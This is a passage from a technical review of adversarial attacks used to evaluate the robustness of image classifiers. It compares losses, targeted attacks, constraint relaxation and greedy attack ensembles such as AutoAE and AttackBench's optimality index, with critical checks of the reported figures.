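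$$\frac{\|a_t - a_{t-1}\|}{\|a_t\|}$$

In an adversarially trained network, this was between 1.2% and 9.1% at the start of the attack, depending on the layer, and between 0.3% and 0.8% four steps later. In a normally trained network, it was still as high as 9.5% after those four steps. Robust networks, which take the most steps to evaluate, therefore offer the most opportunity for reuse.

The method, Spiking-PGD, sets a threshold ρ. If a layer's input has changed by at least that proportion, the layer computes its output as usual; otherwise it reuses its previous output. For example, suppose a layer doubles its input, and the input rises from 1.00 to 1.01. With ρ = 2%, the layer keeps its old output of 2.00 instead of computing 2.02.

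When a layer reuses a stored output, that output no longer depends on the current input, so automatic differentiation returns a gradient of zero in the backward pass and PGD has no direction to move in. Hou and colleagues therefore insert the missing derivative by hand. If the gradient at the output of the doubling layer is 0.3, they pass back 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, as if the layer had just computed its output. Without this correction, the attack was much weaker when computation was limited.

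With the same amount of computation, Spiking-PGD reduced accuracy more than PGD and two related attacks did on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet. Its advantage was largest when the computation allowed was well below the reference of 20 steps. Hou and colleagues also prove that the best choice of layers to recompute is at least as good as the best early stop, since an early stop is one such choice, in which every layer runs up to some step and none runs after it. The proof does not show that a simple threshold finds the best choice, or even a better one than stopping early.

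The most detailed numbers come from adversarial training, which runs the attack throughout training to generate examples. Compute here means the share of layer operations that the attack performs in full.

| Training attack | Operations computed | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 100% | 80.18% | 48.75% |
| Constant ρ = 0.025 | 45.2% | 80.52% | 48.78% |
| Constant ρ = 0.05 | 14.3% | 86.48% | 37.59% |
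| Falling ρ, λ = 3 | 55.7% | 81.09% | 48.88% |
| Falling ρ, λ = 2 | 44.1% | 82.33% | 47.45% |
| Falling ρ, λ = 1 | 28.4% | 85.25% | 43.66% |

In the last three rows, ρ starts at 0.1 and decays to zero over 200 rounds of training, faster for larger λ. Hou and colleagues state that the run with λ = 2 nearly matches ordinary adversarial training with under 30% of the computation, but in their detailed results that run used 44%. The run that used less than 30% lost five points of robust accuracy. These figures support a saving of at most about 55% with no loss.

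The row with ρ = 0.05 shows what happens when the threshold is too high. The attack uses exactly one seventh of the full computation, as a seven-step attack would if it computed the first step in full and reused every layer afterwards. This can happen easily because once the first layer reuses its output, the next layer's input is unchanged, so that layer and every later one reuse their outputs too. The attack then repeats the gradient from its first step.

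Running time would also fall less than the compute figures suggest. The method still computes a gradient in the backward pass for a layer that reuses its output, so most of the saving is in the forward pass. The measured gradients also changed much more than the activations. In the robust network, the gradient at the last layer still changed by 19% per step when the activations had almost stopped changing.

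Reusing activations complicates the stopping rules. A step that reuses them produces approximate logits, so the evaluator has to confirm an apparent success with a complete forward pass. The gradient also depends on the stored outputs as well as the current image, so returning to an earlier point no longer proves that PGD is in a loop.

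## Losses, target classes and relaxed constraints

A better loss can also strengthen an attack without adding computation, because the direction of each PGD step depends on the loss. PGD can't directly maximise misclassification, which is what the evaluator counts, because most small changes to an image leave the label unchanged. It needs a substitute loss with a usable gradient, and the common substitutes fail in different situations.

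### Three losses on one set of logits

A classifier might give a picture of a cat logits of 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog", 1 for "truck" and 0 for "ship". The softmax turns these into probabilities of 86.2%, 11.7%, 1.6% and 0.6%. The table shows how fast three losses rise as each logit rises. The logit margin loss is the negative of the margin, and the probability margin loss is the same difference calculated with probabilities instead of logits.

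| Loss | Formula | Cat | Dog | Truck | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | $-\log p_y$ | −0.138 | +0.117 | +0.016 | +0.006 |
| Logit margin | $\max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y$ | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability margin | $\max_{i \neq y} p_i - p_y$ | −0.220 | +0.204 | +0.012 | +0.004 |

All three losses push "cat" down and mostly push "dog" up. Cross-entropy puts about 16% of its upward push on "truck" and "ship", compared with 7% for the probability margin and none for the logit margin. As the probability of "dog" approaches that of "cat", the probability margin's push on the other two classes shrinks to zero.

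The size of these gradients hardly matters under an ℓ∞ budget, because PGD keeps only their signs, unless they round to zero. Croce and Hein replaced cross-entropy because its gradient can do this. The probability margin has the same flaw. If the logits were 100 times larger, its gradient would also round to zero, while the logit margin's gradient would still have entries of −1 and +1.

Cross-entropy has a second flaw, which also affects networks with ordinary logits. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, give a real example with two perturbed versions of the same image:

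| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true class | 30.25% | 34.74% |
| Highest probability of a wrong class | 20.24% | 57.45% |
| Cross-entropy | 1.196 | 1.057 |
| Logit margin loss | −0.402 | 0.503 |
| Probability margin loss | −0.100 | 0.227 |
| Label | Right | Wrong |

Maximising cross-entropy selects version 1, which fails. The loss depends only on the true class's probability, and an attack can lower that by spreading the lost probability over many wrong classes without any of them overtaking the true one. Both margin losses rank the versions correctly. On a robust 18-layer network, PGD with cross-entropy failed on 190 CIFAR-10 images where an attack using the logit margin succeeded. PGD's failed images had an average cross-entropy 0.105 higher than the successful ones.

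### Aiming at one class at a time

The logit margin loss pushes the image towards whichever wrong class currently has the highest logit, even if no allowed perturbation can make the model predict that class. Suppose an attacker can change only one colour value of the cat picture, by up to 8 levels. The "cat" logit stays at 5 and the "ship" logit at 0. Each level of brightening raises the "dog" logit by 0.2 and lowers the "truck" logit by 0.6.

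| Change in levels | Dog | Truck | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | 1.4 | 5.8 | Truck |
| 0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | Cat |
| +8 | 4.6 | −3.8 | Cat |

With all three losses, an attack that starts from the original image brightens it and ends at +8, with "dog" still 0.4 short of overtaking the correct class. With random starts, the logit margin attack succeeds only if it begins below −2.5, where "truck" is ahead of "dog". This is true of 34% of starts. An attack aimed at "truck" succeeds from any start.

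*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) introduces MultiTargeted, an attack based on this idea. Each restart targets a different wrong class *t* and maximises $z_t - z_y$. If the network is linear over the allowed region, so is this difference, and PGD reaches its maximum over that region from any starting point. With *K* classes, the best of the *K* − 1 results is then the strongest possible attack. The logit margin loss, in contrast, is the maximum of several linear functions and can have a separate peak for each, so PGD may stop at a peak that isn't the highest.

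Gowal and colleagues tested this on a million random linear classifiers with three classes. PGD with a single loss and two restarts broke 96.16% of the breakable inputs, but only 92.39% of those with just one wrong class within reach. MultiTargeted broke all of them. The disadvantage of a single loss is therefore likely to be largest on good classifiers, which leave few wrong classes within reach.

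Adversarially trained networks are often close to linear near a test image. On MadryLab's CIFAR-10 network, MultiTargeted reduced accuracy to 44.05%, and tuned PGD with equal computation reduced it to 44.51%. On a network trained with TRADES, the figures were 53.07% and 53.70%. On MadryLab's MNIST network, which is much less linear, PGD was the stronger attack, reducing accuracy to 88.21% compared with 88.43% for MultiTargeted. The choice of attack can also change a comparison between defences. Under ordinary PGD, an ImageNet network with added "denoising" blocks looked more robust than the same network without them, but under MultiTargeted the two were about equal.

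Giving every wrong class a full run multiplies the computation by 9 on CIFAR-10, 99 on CIFAR-100 and 999 on ImageNet. Gowal and colleagues kept the total fixed by dividing the restarts among the classes, which is easy with 180 restarts but impossible with five. They also tried targeting only the classes with the highest logits. Two classes were enough to clearly beat PGD with equal computation on three of four CIFAR-10 networks.

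### Ranking classes and stopping at the first success

*Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (Gao, Wang et al., 2022) developed that shortcut into a fast attack, the minimum-margin attack (MM). MM ranks the wrong classes by their probability on the original image, then runs 20 steps targeting the most probable one, using the loss $z_t - z_y$ and APGD's rule for the step size. If the model misclassifies the resulting image, MM moves on to the next image; otherwise it tries the next class.

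The MM3 version stops after three classes and MM5 after five. MM+ tries nine classes with up to 100 steps each. The times below are for the whole test set on one graphics processor, with an 18-layer network for each dataset. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Time | SVHN accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 51.14% | 60 s | 57.68% | 166 s |
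| APGD with the DLR loss, untargeted | 48.85% | 305 s | 50.64% | 871 s |
| MM3 | 46.69% | 126 s | 49.15% | 332 s |
| MM5 | 46.34% | 182 s | 48.69% | 587 s |
| MM+ | 46.11% | 1,421 s | 47.29% | 4,431 s |
| AutoAttack, untargeted | 46.43% | 3,885 s | 48.44% | 11,146 s |
| AutoAttack, targeted | 46.12% | 5,970 s | 47.36% | 25,116 s |

Gao and colleagues report that MM performs comparably to AutoAttack in 3% of the time, but that figure compares MM3 with an untargeted version of AutoAttack. MM3 leaves accuracy 0.57 percentage points higher on CIFAR-10 and 1.79 points higher on SVHN than the standard AutoAttack, which includes targeted attacks. MM+ matches the standard version on both datasets in a quarter of the time or less.

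Much of the time saved comes from leaving out Square and FAB, as with other fast attacks. APGD with the DLR loss is a fairer baseline, and MM3 still lowers CIFAR-10 accuracy by 2.16 points more than that baseline does, in 41% of the time.

MM3 tries three target classes instead of nine on CIFAR-10, which cuts the running time by 66%. Stopping at the first success brings the reduction to 76%. On CIFAR-100, the combined reduction is 98.5%, because MM3 tries only three of the 99 target classes.

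Ranking the classes after a brief attack on the image could improve the ranking, because the most promising class may change as the image does. When Gao and colleagues tested this, a single gradient step before the ranking recovered 43% of the accuracy gap between targeting three classes and nine on CIFAR-10, 62% on SVHN and 71% on CIFAR-100. They judged the improvement too small to justify the extra computation, but their results suggest otherwise, since one step adds little to the 60 that MM3 runs on each surviving image.

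Gao and colleagues also compared ways of scaling the loss once the target class is fixed. With 20 PGD steps per class, attacks using the plain logit difference succeeded on 5,219 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 5,172 for the difference between probabilities and 5,078 for the targeted DLR loss. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the DLR loss's protection against rescaled logits is unnecessary for the plain difference, because multiplying every logit by the same positive factor doesn't change the sign of the difference's gradient.

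### The probability margin attack

The probability margin did better in a later study that didn't fix the target class. In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) compared losses on 29 leading RobustBench networks and built the probability margin attack (PMA) around this loss. The table shows the accuracy of three of these networks under each attack. Every attack above the last two rows takes 100 steps.

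| Attack | WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | WRN-70-16, CIFAR-100 | ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy | 70.65% | 48.19% | 58.42% |
| PGD, DLR | 68.65% | 43.93% | 59.17% |
| PGD, logit margin | 68.62% | 43.90% | 58.63% |
| PGD, probability margin | 68.47% | 43.66% | 57.24% |
| PGD, MIFPE | 67.95% | 43.03% | 56.69% |
| Two stages, logit margin | 67.79% | 42.86% | 56.64% |
| Two stages, probability margin (PMA) | 67.72% | 42.83% | 56.53% |
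| PMA with multi-target APGD | 67.63% | 42.63% | 56.36% |
| AutoAttack | 67.75% | 42.68% | 56.42% |

With plain PGD, the probability margin beat cross-entropy, DLR and the logit margin on all 29 networks, by 0.03 to 1.56 points over the best of those three. The gains were largest on ImageNet, which has the most classes. But MIFPE, a loss that Yu and Xu (2023) designed in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating Point* to limit rounding errors in the gradient, did better still on 28 of the 29. The exception was an ImageNet network that mixes two classifiers, where robust accuracy was 62.53% with MIFPE and 59.20% with the probability margin.

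PMA outperforms these attacks mainly because it has two stages. In Xie and colleagues' settings, the first 25 steps only lower the probability of the true class, $p_y$. The gradient of $-p_y$ is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p_y$, so it has the same signs, and these steps are ordinary cross-entropy steps. The remaining 75 steps maximise the probability margin. In each stage, the step size starts at 2ε and falls to zero.

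On the WRN-28-10, adding the first stage lowered accuracy by 0.75 points, while replacing the logit margin with the probability margin in the two-stage attack lowered it by only 0.07. An earlier paper, *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos, 2022), also found that switching losses during a run helps. In that study, the logit margin was the most reliable single loss on average, though it sometimes did worse than cross-entropy. Combining cross-entropy with the logit margin in one run lowered accuracy by a further 1.05 points on average, and combining it with DLR lowered accuracy by 1.39, probably because cross-entropy keeps several wrong classes as possible targets before the attack narrows to one.

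PMA alone came within 0.37 points of AutoAttack on every network and beat it on two, in about 3% of the time. Xie and colleagues recommend pairing PMA with APGD aimed at nine classes in turn. This pair took 25% of AutoAttack's time and left accuracy 0.02 to 0.15 points lower on all 29 networks. An ensemble of 17 attacks lowered accuracy by at most another 0.08 points on nine of ten CIFAR-10 networks, and by another 0.84 points on the tenth, which combines two classifiers.

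Fixing the target class removes most of the difference between margins, although the results of Gao and colleagues and of Xie and colleagues seem to conflict over which margin is better. When Xie and colleagues paired PMA with multi-target APGD, the choice of probability margin, logit margin or DLR for the second attack changed the result by at most 0.06 points.

#### Sequential difference maximisation

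SDM, the 2026 attack by Liu, Hu and colleagues, extends the use of stages. It first lowers the true class's probability, as PMA does. Each later stage raises the highest wrong-class probability relative to the true class's while lowering the probability of another class, first the one ranked second, then the one ranked third, and so on. A 100-step run has two cycles of five stages, with ten steps per stage.

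On four CIFAR-10 networks, SDM's success rate was 4.2 percentage points higher than APGD's with the same 500 steps. SDM beat an attack using the logit margin by only 1.8 points, so much of its gain over APGD probably comes from using a better loss. On eight CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks, SDM's success rate was on average 0.25 points below AutoAttack's, with 15% to 20% of the computation. Replacing APGD with SDM inside AutoAttack raised AutoAttack's success rate by 0.41 points. Liu, Hu and colleagues don't compare SDM with MM or PMA, which also come close to AutoAttack with a small fraction of its computation.

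### Relaxing the perturbation budget

The attacks so far clip every step to the perturbation budget. The constraint relaxation attack, or CR, by Pan and colleagues lets the image leave the allowed region for a while, in the hope of getting around a local peak. It works as follows:

1. Run PGD on the image and rank the wrong classes by their probability at the resulting point.
2. Return to the original image and attack the top class. The loss is the cross-entropy for the true class minus the cross-entropy for the target, which simplifies to $z_t - z_y$, the MultiTargeted loss.
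3. After each step, clip the image to the current bound, which may be larger than ε, and continue from there.
4. Clip a copy of the image to the real budget and check whether the network mislabels it. If so, stop.
5. If 150 steps fail, move on to the next class. The attack tries log *K* classes, which for ten classes means two or three, depending on the base of the logarithm.

The step size halves every 30 steps, and the bound depends on it. With a budget of 8 levels, the schedule is:

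| Steps | Step size | Bound for 10 steps | Next 10 steps | One step | Last 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | 4 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| 31–60 | 2 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| 61–90 | 1 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| 91–120 | 0.5 | 8.5 | 8 | 7.5 | 8 |
| 121–150 | 0.25 | 8.25 | 8 | 7.75 | 8 |

For example, a colour value at +7 can move to +11 in the first ten steps. The attack computes the next gradient from the image at +11 but tests the network on a copy with that value reduced to +8, so every success it reports is a valid adversarial example. The single step with a tighter bound pulls values back towards the original, which Pan and colleagues describe as a partial restart.

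The procedure runs up to five times. Later runs include only images whose margin loss in the previous run was under 0.05, meaning that the attack nearly succeeded on them. This filter works like the discarding rule in A³, but with a fixed threshold instead of a ranking. In the published algorithm, each run starts from the original image without noise, so a retry can differ from the previous run only if the initial PGD run ranks the classes differently.

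Pan and colleagues compared CR with AutoAttack on 105 networks:

| Dataset | Networks with lower accuracy under CR | Saving in forward passes | Saving in backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 54 of 60 | 46.0× | 18.6× |
| CIFAR-100 | 28 of 30 | 27.1× | 12.1× |
| ImageNet | 13 of 15 | 31.2× | 13.0× |
| All | 95 of 105 | 38.3× | 15.9× |

The reported pass counts don't fit the published settings. On the CIFAR-10 WRN-28-10, 67.55% of images survive CR, and each should take at least 150 steps. Even with one target class and no retries, that averages at least 101 backward passes per test image, but Pan and colleagues report 62. Either the runs were shorter than described or the counts leave something out, so the exact savings are uncertain.

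#### What relaxation contributes

Pan and colleagues call relaxation crucial to the attack's effectiveness. They tested this by running CR with the bound fixed at ε and all other settings unchanged:

| Network | AutoAttack | CR | CR without relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-94-16 | 73.71% | 73.59% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, with MeanSparse | 72.08% | 71.85% | 72.12% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-82-8 | 71.59% | 71.42% | 71.61% |
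| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 42.67% | 42.57% | 42.76% |
| CIFAR-100, first WRN-28-10 | 39.18% | 39.13% | 39.27% |
| CIFAR-100, second WRN-28-10 | 38.83% | 38.67% | 38.85% |

Removing relaxation raised accuracy by 0.12 to 0.27 points, which erased CR's lead over AutoAttack on all six networks. The reduced attack still tied AutoAttack or came within 0.09 points of it. The test removed both the enlarged bound and the single tighter step, so it doesn't show which of them helps.

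Relaxation probably contributes almost nothing to the saving in computation. Pan and colleagues give no pass counts for the reduced attack, but most of the steps go to surviving images, which take the same number of steps with or without relaxation. Relaxation may even add forward passes, because checking the clipped copy takes a separate one whenever the image is outside the budget. The saving must then come from leaving out Square and FAB, targeting two or three classes instead of nine, and retrying few images. On the WRN-28-10, CR uses about a tenth as many backward passes as APGD with the DLR loss. Trying fewer classes would account for a factor of 3 to 4.5 in this roughly tenfold reduction, and shorter runs presumably account for the rest.

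The last few tenths of a point of accuracy are still hard to remove by other means. When Pan and colleagues added relaxation to the APGD part of AutoAttack, accuracy fell by only 0.03 and 0.05 points on two networks, so the gain from relaxation depends on the attack it is added to. On the same two networks, CR itself broke 18 and 15 images that AutoAttack missed, and failed on 0 and 5 that AutoAttack broke.

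Xie and colleagues tested ten of the same CIFAR-10 networks as Pan and colleagues, and the two studies' AutoAttack results differ by at most 0.04 points. On nine of these networks, CR ended within 0.08 points of the ensemble of 17 attacks. On the tenth, which combines two classifiers, CR ended 0.28 points above the ensemble. Such close agreement between two very different methods suggests that both are near the limit of what gradient attacks can find on ordinary robust networks, although both may also miss the same adversarial examples.

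## Dividing a budget among several attacks

Attacks are complementary to the extent that each breaks inputs the others miss. Two attacks that each break half of a test set may together break all of it, or they may break the same half, so that running both gains nothing. Their individual success rates are the same in both cases, so an evaluator with a limited number of steps has to judge each attack by how many inputs it breaks that the attacks already chosen miss.

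In this made-up example, three attacks each break four of eight inputs:

| Attack | Steps per input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | | |
| Y | 25 | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | |
| Z | 40 | | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |

A greedy evaluator always picks the attack that breaks the most new inputs per step. X comes first, with 4/20 = 0.20 inputs per step, compared with 0.16 for Y and 0.10 for Z. After X, the only new input Y breaks is input 5, so its rate drops to 1/25 = 0.04. Z still breaks three new inputs, at a rate of 3/40 = 0.075, so the evaluator runs it second even though it is the slowest attack. Together, X and Z break seven inputs in 60 steps, and Y would add none. An evaluator who ranked the attacks by their separate rates would have run Y before Z and needed 85 steps to break the same seven.

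Y's contribution fell from four inputs to one and then to none as the ensemble grew. Kulik, Schwartz and Shachnai (2021), in *A Refined Analysis of Submodular Greedy*, call a function *f* on sets submodular if it has such diminishing returns:

$$f(A \cup \{e\}) - f(A) \;\ge\; f(B \cup \{e\}) - f(B) \qquad \text{whenever } A \subseteq B \text{ and } e \notin B$$

The number of inputs an ensemble breaks is always submodular, because adding attacks to the ensemble can only shrink the set of unbroken inputs.

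### AutoAE

Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, turned the greedy rule into a method called AutoAE. It chooses pairs of an attack *a* and a number of steps *t*. If *Q(E)* is the share of correctly classified images that an ensemble *E* breaks, each round adds the pair with the largest

$$\frac{Q(E \oplus \langle a, t\rangle) - Q(E)}{t}$$

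where ⊕ means adding the pair to the ensemble. AutoAE stops when no pair breaks another image, or when the best pair would exceed a cap on total steps. It then deletes any run of an attack if the ensemble also contains a longer run of the same attack. This assumes that the longer run breaks everything the shorter one did, which isn't certain for APGD, since its step-size checks depend on the planned length of the run.

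The search takes little compute once the candidate attacks have run. Liu, Peng and Tang ran every attack in advance at eight lengths and stored the results, so testing a combination only required looking up which images its attacks had broken. For ℓ∞ the candidates were APGD with cross-entropy, APGD with the DLR loss, FAB, MultiTargeted and the Carlini–Wagner attack, an older attack based on logit differences. For ℓ2 they added DDN. Each attack had one start, and the cap was 1,000 steps.

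Each norm has its own ensemble, built using 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images and a single network. The networks chosen ranked only 49th and 14th on their leaderboards, to test whether an ensemble built on a weak defence would work on stronger ones. The greedy search took seven rounds for ℓ∞, with four attacks left after deletions, and five rounds for ℓ2, with three left. Both ensembles contain MultiTargeted and the two versions of APGD.

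#### What the guarantee covers

Submodularity gives AutoAE a performance guarantee. Let *T* be the number of steps the finished ensemble uses, *Q\** the highest success rate that any ensemble from the same candidates can reach in *T* steps, and Δ the gap between *Q\** and the current success rate. Adding the whole of that best ensemble would close the gap in at most *T* steps. Because of diminishing returns, at least one of its attacks must gain Δ/*T* or more per step on its own. The greedy choice is at least as good, so a round of *t* steps leaves a gap of at most

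$$\Delta\left(1 - \frac{t}{T}\right)$$

Four rounds of equal length leave at most 0.75⁴, or 31.6%, of the original gap. With more, shorter rounds, this limit rises towards 1/*e*, or 36.8%. AutoAE therefore always reaches at least 1 − 1/*e*, or 63.2%, of the best possible success rate.

This guarantee is loose for a field where competing attacks can differ by only hundredths of a percentage point. If the best ensemble could break 40% of the correctly classified images, AutoAE would be guaranteed to break only 25.3%.

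The guarantee is also relative to the best result possible in the steps AutoAE used, which may be far fewer than the cap. Suppose the cap is 100 steps, a one-step attack breaks 2 of 100 images, and a 100-step attack breaks 90. AutoAE picks the one-step attack because it breaks more images per step, then stops at 2 images because too few steps remain for the other attack. The theorem still holds, because nothing better was possible in one step. Kulik and colleagues note that under a fixed cap, greedy selection by gain per unit of budget can achieve an arbitrarily small share of the optimum. They prove that running the greedy search from every possible choice of up to two items and keeping the best result restores the 63.2% guarantee. AutoAE's ℓ∞ pool has 40 pairs, so this would take 821 searches through stored results, with no new attack runs.

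A second theorem by Liu, Peng and Tang states that, without a cap, the average number of steps AutoAE needs to break an image is at most four times the smallest possible. It rests on a result by Streeter and Golovin, which *Scenario Submodular Cover* (2016) states for schedules that end once they achieve everything possible. A robust network has images that no attack breaks, which make the average infinite for every ensemble, so the bound is informative only without those images.

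Both theorems apply only to the images and network used to build the ensemble, with the attacks' random seeds fixed. Reusing the ensemble on other networks therefore has to be justified by experiments.

#### Results on 45 networks

Liu, Peng and Tang applied the two ensembles unchanged to 45 networks from RobustBench. On 29 of them, AutoAE lowered accuracy below the lowest figure known at the time.

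| Setting | Networks | New lowest accuracies | Improvement on AutoAttack, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 20 | 15 | 0.01 to 0.17 on 19, 0.46 on one |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 15 | 4 | None on 11, 0.01 to 0.10 on three, 3.28 on one |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 5 | 5 | 0.02 to 0.07 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 5 | 5 | 0.18 to 1.44 |

The median improvement in the first row is about five images in 10,000. Still, AutoAE never did worse than AutoAttack, even though it doesn't use Square.

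The 0.46-point gain may not be real. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) tests the same network at a budget of 0.031 and reports the same AutoAttack figure of 59.64%. Liu, Peng and Tang state that they matched each defence's budget, but they list this network under 8/255. Its accuracy falls by an average of 3.8 points for each 1/255 added to the budget, so the slightly larger budget alone would lower it by about 0.36 points. The 3.28-point gain under ℓ2 also needs checking, since accuracy changed by no more than 0.10 points for any of the other 14 networks in that row.

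Another result is even harder to believe. Liu, Peng and Tang report that an ensemble built specifically for the top CIFAR-10 network reduced its accuracy to 46.3%, compared with 66.53% under the general ensemble. That would mean that four attacks closely resembling those already in use fooled the network on about 2,000 more images. An error seems more likely, and publishing the adversarial examples would settle the question.

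AutoAE's closest predecessor, *Composite Adversarial Attacks* (2020), uses an evolutionary search, which repeatedly mutates and recombines the best attack sequences found so far. It runs its attacks in series, each starting from the image the previous one produced, whereas AutoAE's attacks all start afresh. Of the 13 networks both methods attacked, AutoAE reduced accuracy further on nine and tied on three. It also took about half the computing time to construct. The older method searched separately for each network, which should have given it an advantage.

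### AttackBench and the optimality index

AutoAE measures success at one perturbation budget. An evaluator choosing attacks for the whole robustness curve needs a score that covers every budget. Cinà and colleagues introduced one in AttackBench, a benchmark that compares attacks rather than defences.

AttackBench tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine networks. It wraps each network in code that counts forward and backward passes, and it stops the attack after 2,000 passes per image, which is enough for 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. It keeps the best adversarial example found at any point in the run. For attacks with a fixed perturbation budget, it also searches for the smallest budget at which they succeed.

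The yardstick is the attack frontier. For each image, this is the smallest distance that any attack in the pool has found:

$$d_{a^*}(x) = \min_{a} d_a(x)$$

The frontier's robustness curve is the lowest that the pool can produce. Scionis and colleagues use the name Attack Optimality Index, or AOI, for the score that measures how close a single attack comes to it. Let $\rho_a(\varepsilon)$ be the accuracy left by attack *a* at budget ε, and $\varepsilon_{\min}$ the smallest budget at which the frontier's accuracy reaches zero. The area under the attack's curve and the index are then

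$$R_a = \int_0^{\varepsilon_{\min}} \rho_a(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon \qquad\qquad \mathrm{AOI}(a) = \frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min} - R_a}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min} - R_{a^*}}$$

where $\rho(0)$ is the ordinary accuracy. The product $\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min}$ is the area under the curve of an attack that never succeeds within $\varepsilon_{\min}$, which scores 0. An attack that matches the frontier on every image scores 1, or 100%.

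The area under a robustness curve equals the average distance to the adversarial examples found, so the index is easy to compute by hand. In the earlier example, the network classified nine of the ten images correctly. On those nine, attack A's distances add up to 100 levels, attack B's to 102 and the frontier's to 92, with distances beyond $\varepsilon_{\min}$ = 21 counted as 21. An attack that never succeeded would have a total of 9 × 21 = 189. The index is therefore (189 − 100)/(189 − 92) = 91.8% for A and 89.7% for B.

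Scores near 100% are partly a product of the scale. Together, A and B score 100% by definition, although neither found the true smallest distance on five of the ten images. If a third attack that found all the true distances joined the pool, the ensemble of A and B would drop to 95.7%. The hardest image also has a large influence. If both attacks had needed 60 levels for image 10, A's index would have risen from 91.8% to 98.0%, with its results on the other nine unchanged.

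In AttackBench, no attack reached 100% on average under any norm. The best ℓ∞ attack on CIFAR-10 was a targeted version of APGD with 97.6%, just ahead of ordinary APGD with 97.5%.

The same attack can also score very differently in different software libraries. Under the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all changes, APGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in its original code and 26% in a library called ART. ART used five random starts by default instead of one, which used up the queries before the attack could try smaller budgets. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, the original code scored 39.1% with the cross-entropy loss, and another library's version scored 97% with the DLR loss. An evaluator who assembles an ensemble therefore has to test each attack's code and settings.

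### Minimum-norm ensembles

Scionis and colleagues use the AOI to decide how many queries each attack gets. Their pool contains seven minimum-norm attacks. FMN and PDPGD work under all four norms in the study, including ℓ0, which is the number of values changed. The others are ALMA for ℓ1 and ℓ2, DDN and PDGD for ℓ2, σ-zero for ℓ0, and a new version of APGD for every norm except ℓ0.

The new version, APGD-min, adjusts the perturbation budget for each image as it runs. It first uses the gradient to estimate the distance to the decision boundary. After a success, it shrinks the budget towards the smallest perturbation found so far, and after a failure, it expands it.

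Each attack runs for 500 steps, or 1,000 queries. The pool also includes runs aimed at each of the nine most likely wrong classes and, for most attacks, five random restarts. For ℓ∞, there are up to 60 runs per image. Together, these runs define the frontier, but finding it takes far too much computation to do for every new network.

The greedy rule looks for a cheaper approximation. From an allocation **q**, which lists the queries given to each run, it considers raising one run's share from $q_a$ to a higher multiple of 100, giving a new allocation **q′**. It picks the change with the largest

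$$\frac{\overline{\mathrm{AOI}}(\mathbf{q}') - \overline{\mathrm{AOI}}(\mathbf{q})}{\hat{q} - q_a}$$

where $\hat{q}$ is the new share and the bar denotes an average over a set of training networks. Extending a run costs only the additional queries, while AutoAE charges the full length again. Scionis and colleagues record the allocation when it reaches 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries. Shares never shrink, so an evaluator can start with the smallest ensemble and extend it later. For ℓ∞, the rule produced these allocations:

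| Attack | 4,000 queries | 8,000 queries | 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMN | 800 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| PDPGD | | | 800 |
| PDPGD, restarts | | | 2,700 |
| APGD-min, cross-entropy | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| APGD-min, cross-entropy, restarts | 100 | 2,100 | 2,400 |
| APGD-min, cross-entropy, targeted | | | 100 |
| APGD-min, DLR | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| APGD-min, DLR, restarts | 1,700 | 3,500 | 3,600 |

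The largest ensemble uses almost three quarters of its queries for random restarts and less than 1% for targeted runs, which are among the strongest attacks at a fixed ℓ∞ budget. The selection rules may contribute to this. A run aimed at the second most likely class can't get more queries than the run aimed at the first, so greedy selection never tests the combined gain from several targets. The ℓ2 ensemble, however, uses 4,700 of its 12,000 queries for targeted runs.

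#### Results on held-out networks

The study covers 30 robust networks, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each. Scionis and colleagues used 17 networks to build the ensembles and held out the other 13 for testing. The average index differed by less than 0.4 points between the two groups under every norm, so the allocations did not overfit the training networks.

The next table compares the ensembles with AutoAttack on the held-out networks. The last two columns show how many networks the 12,000-query ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on, first by the index for the whole curve and then by accuracy at the standard budget.

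| Norm | AutoAttack, average AOI | 4,000 queries | 12,000 queries | Whole curve | Standard budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.83% | 97.83% | 98.94% | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| ℓ2 | 97.14% | 98.83% | 99.56% | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 99.23% | 99.29% | 99.57% | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

For ℓ0, where AutoAttack offers no comparison, the largest ensemble scored between 98.1% and 99.8%.

#### How far the comparison holds

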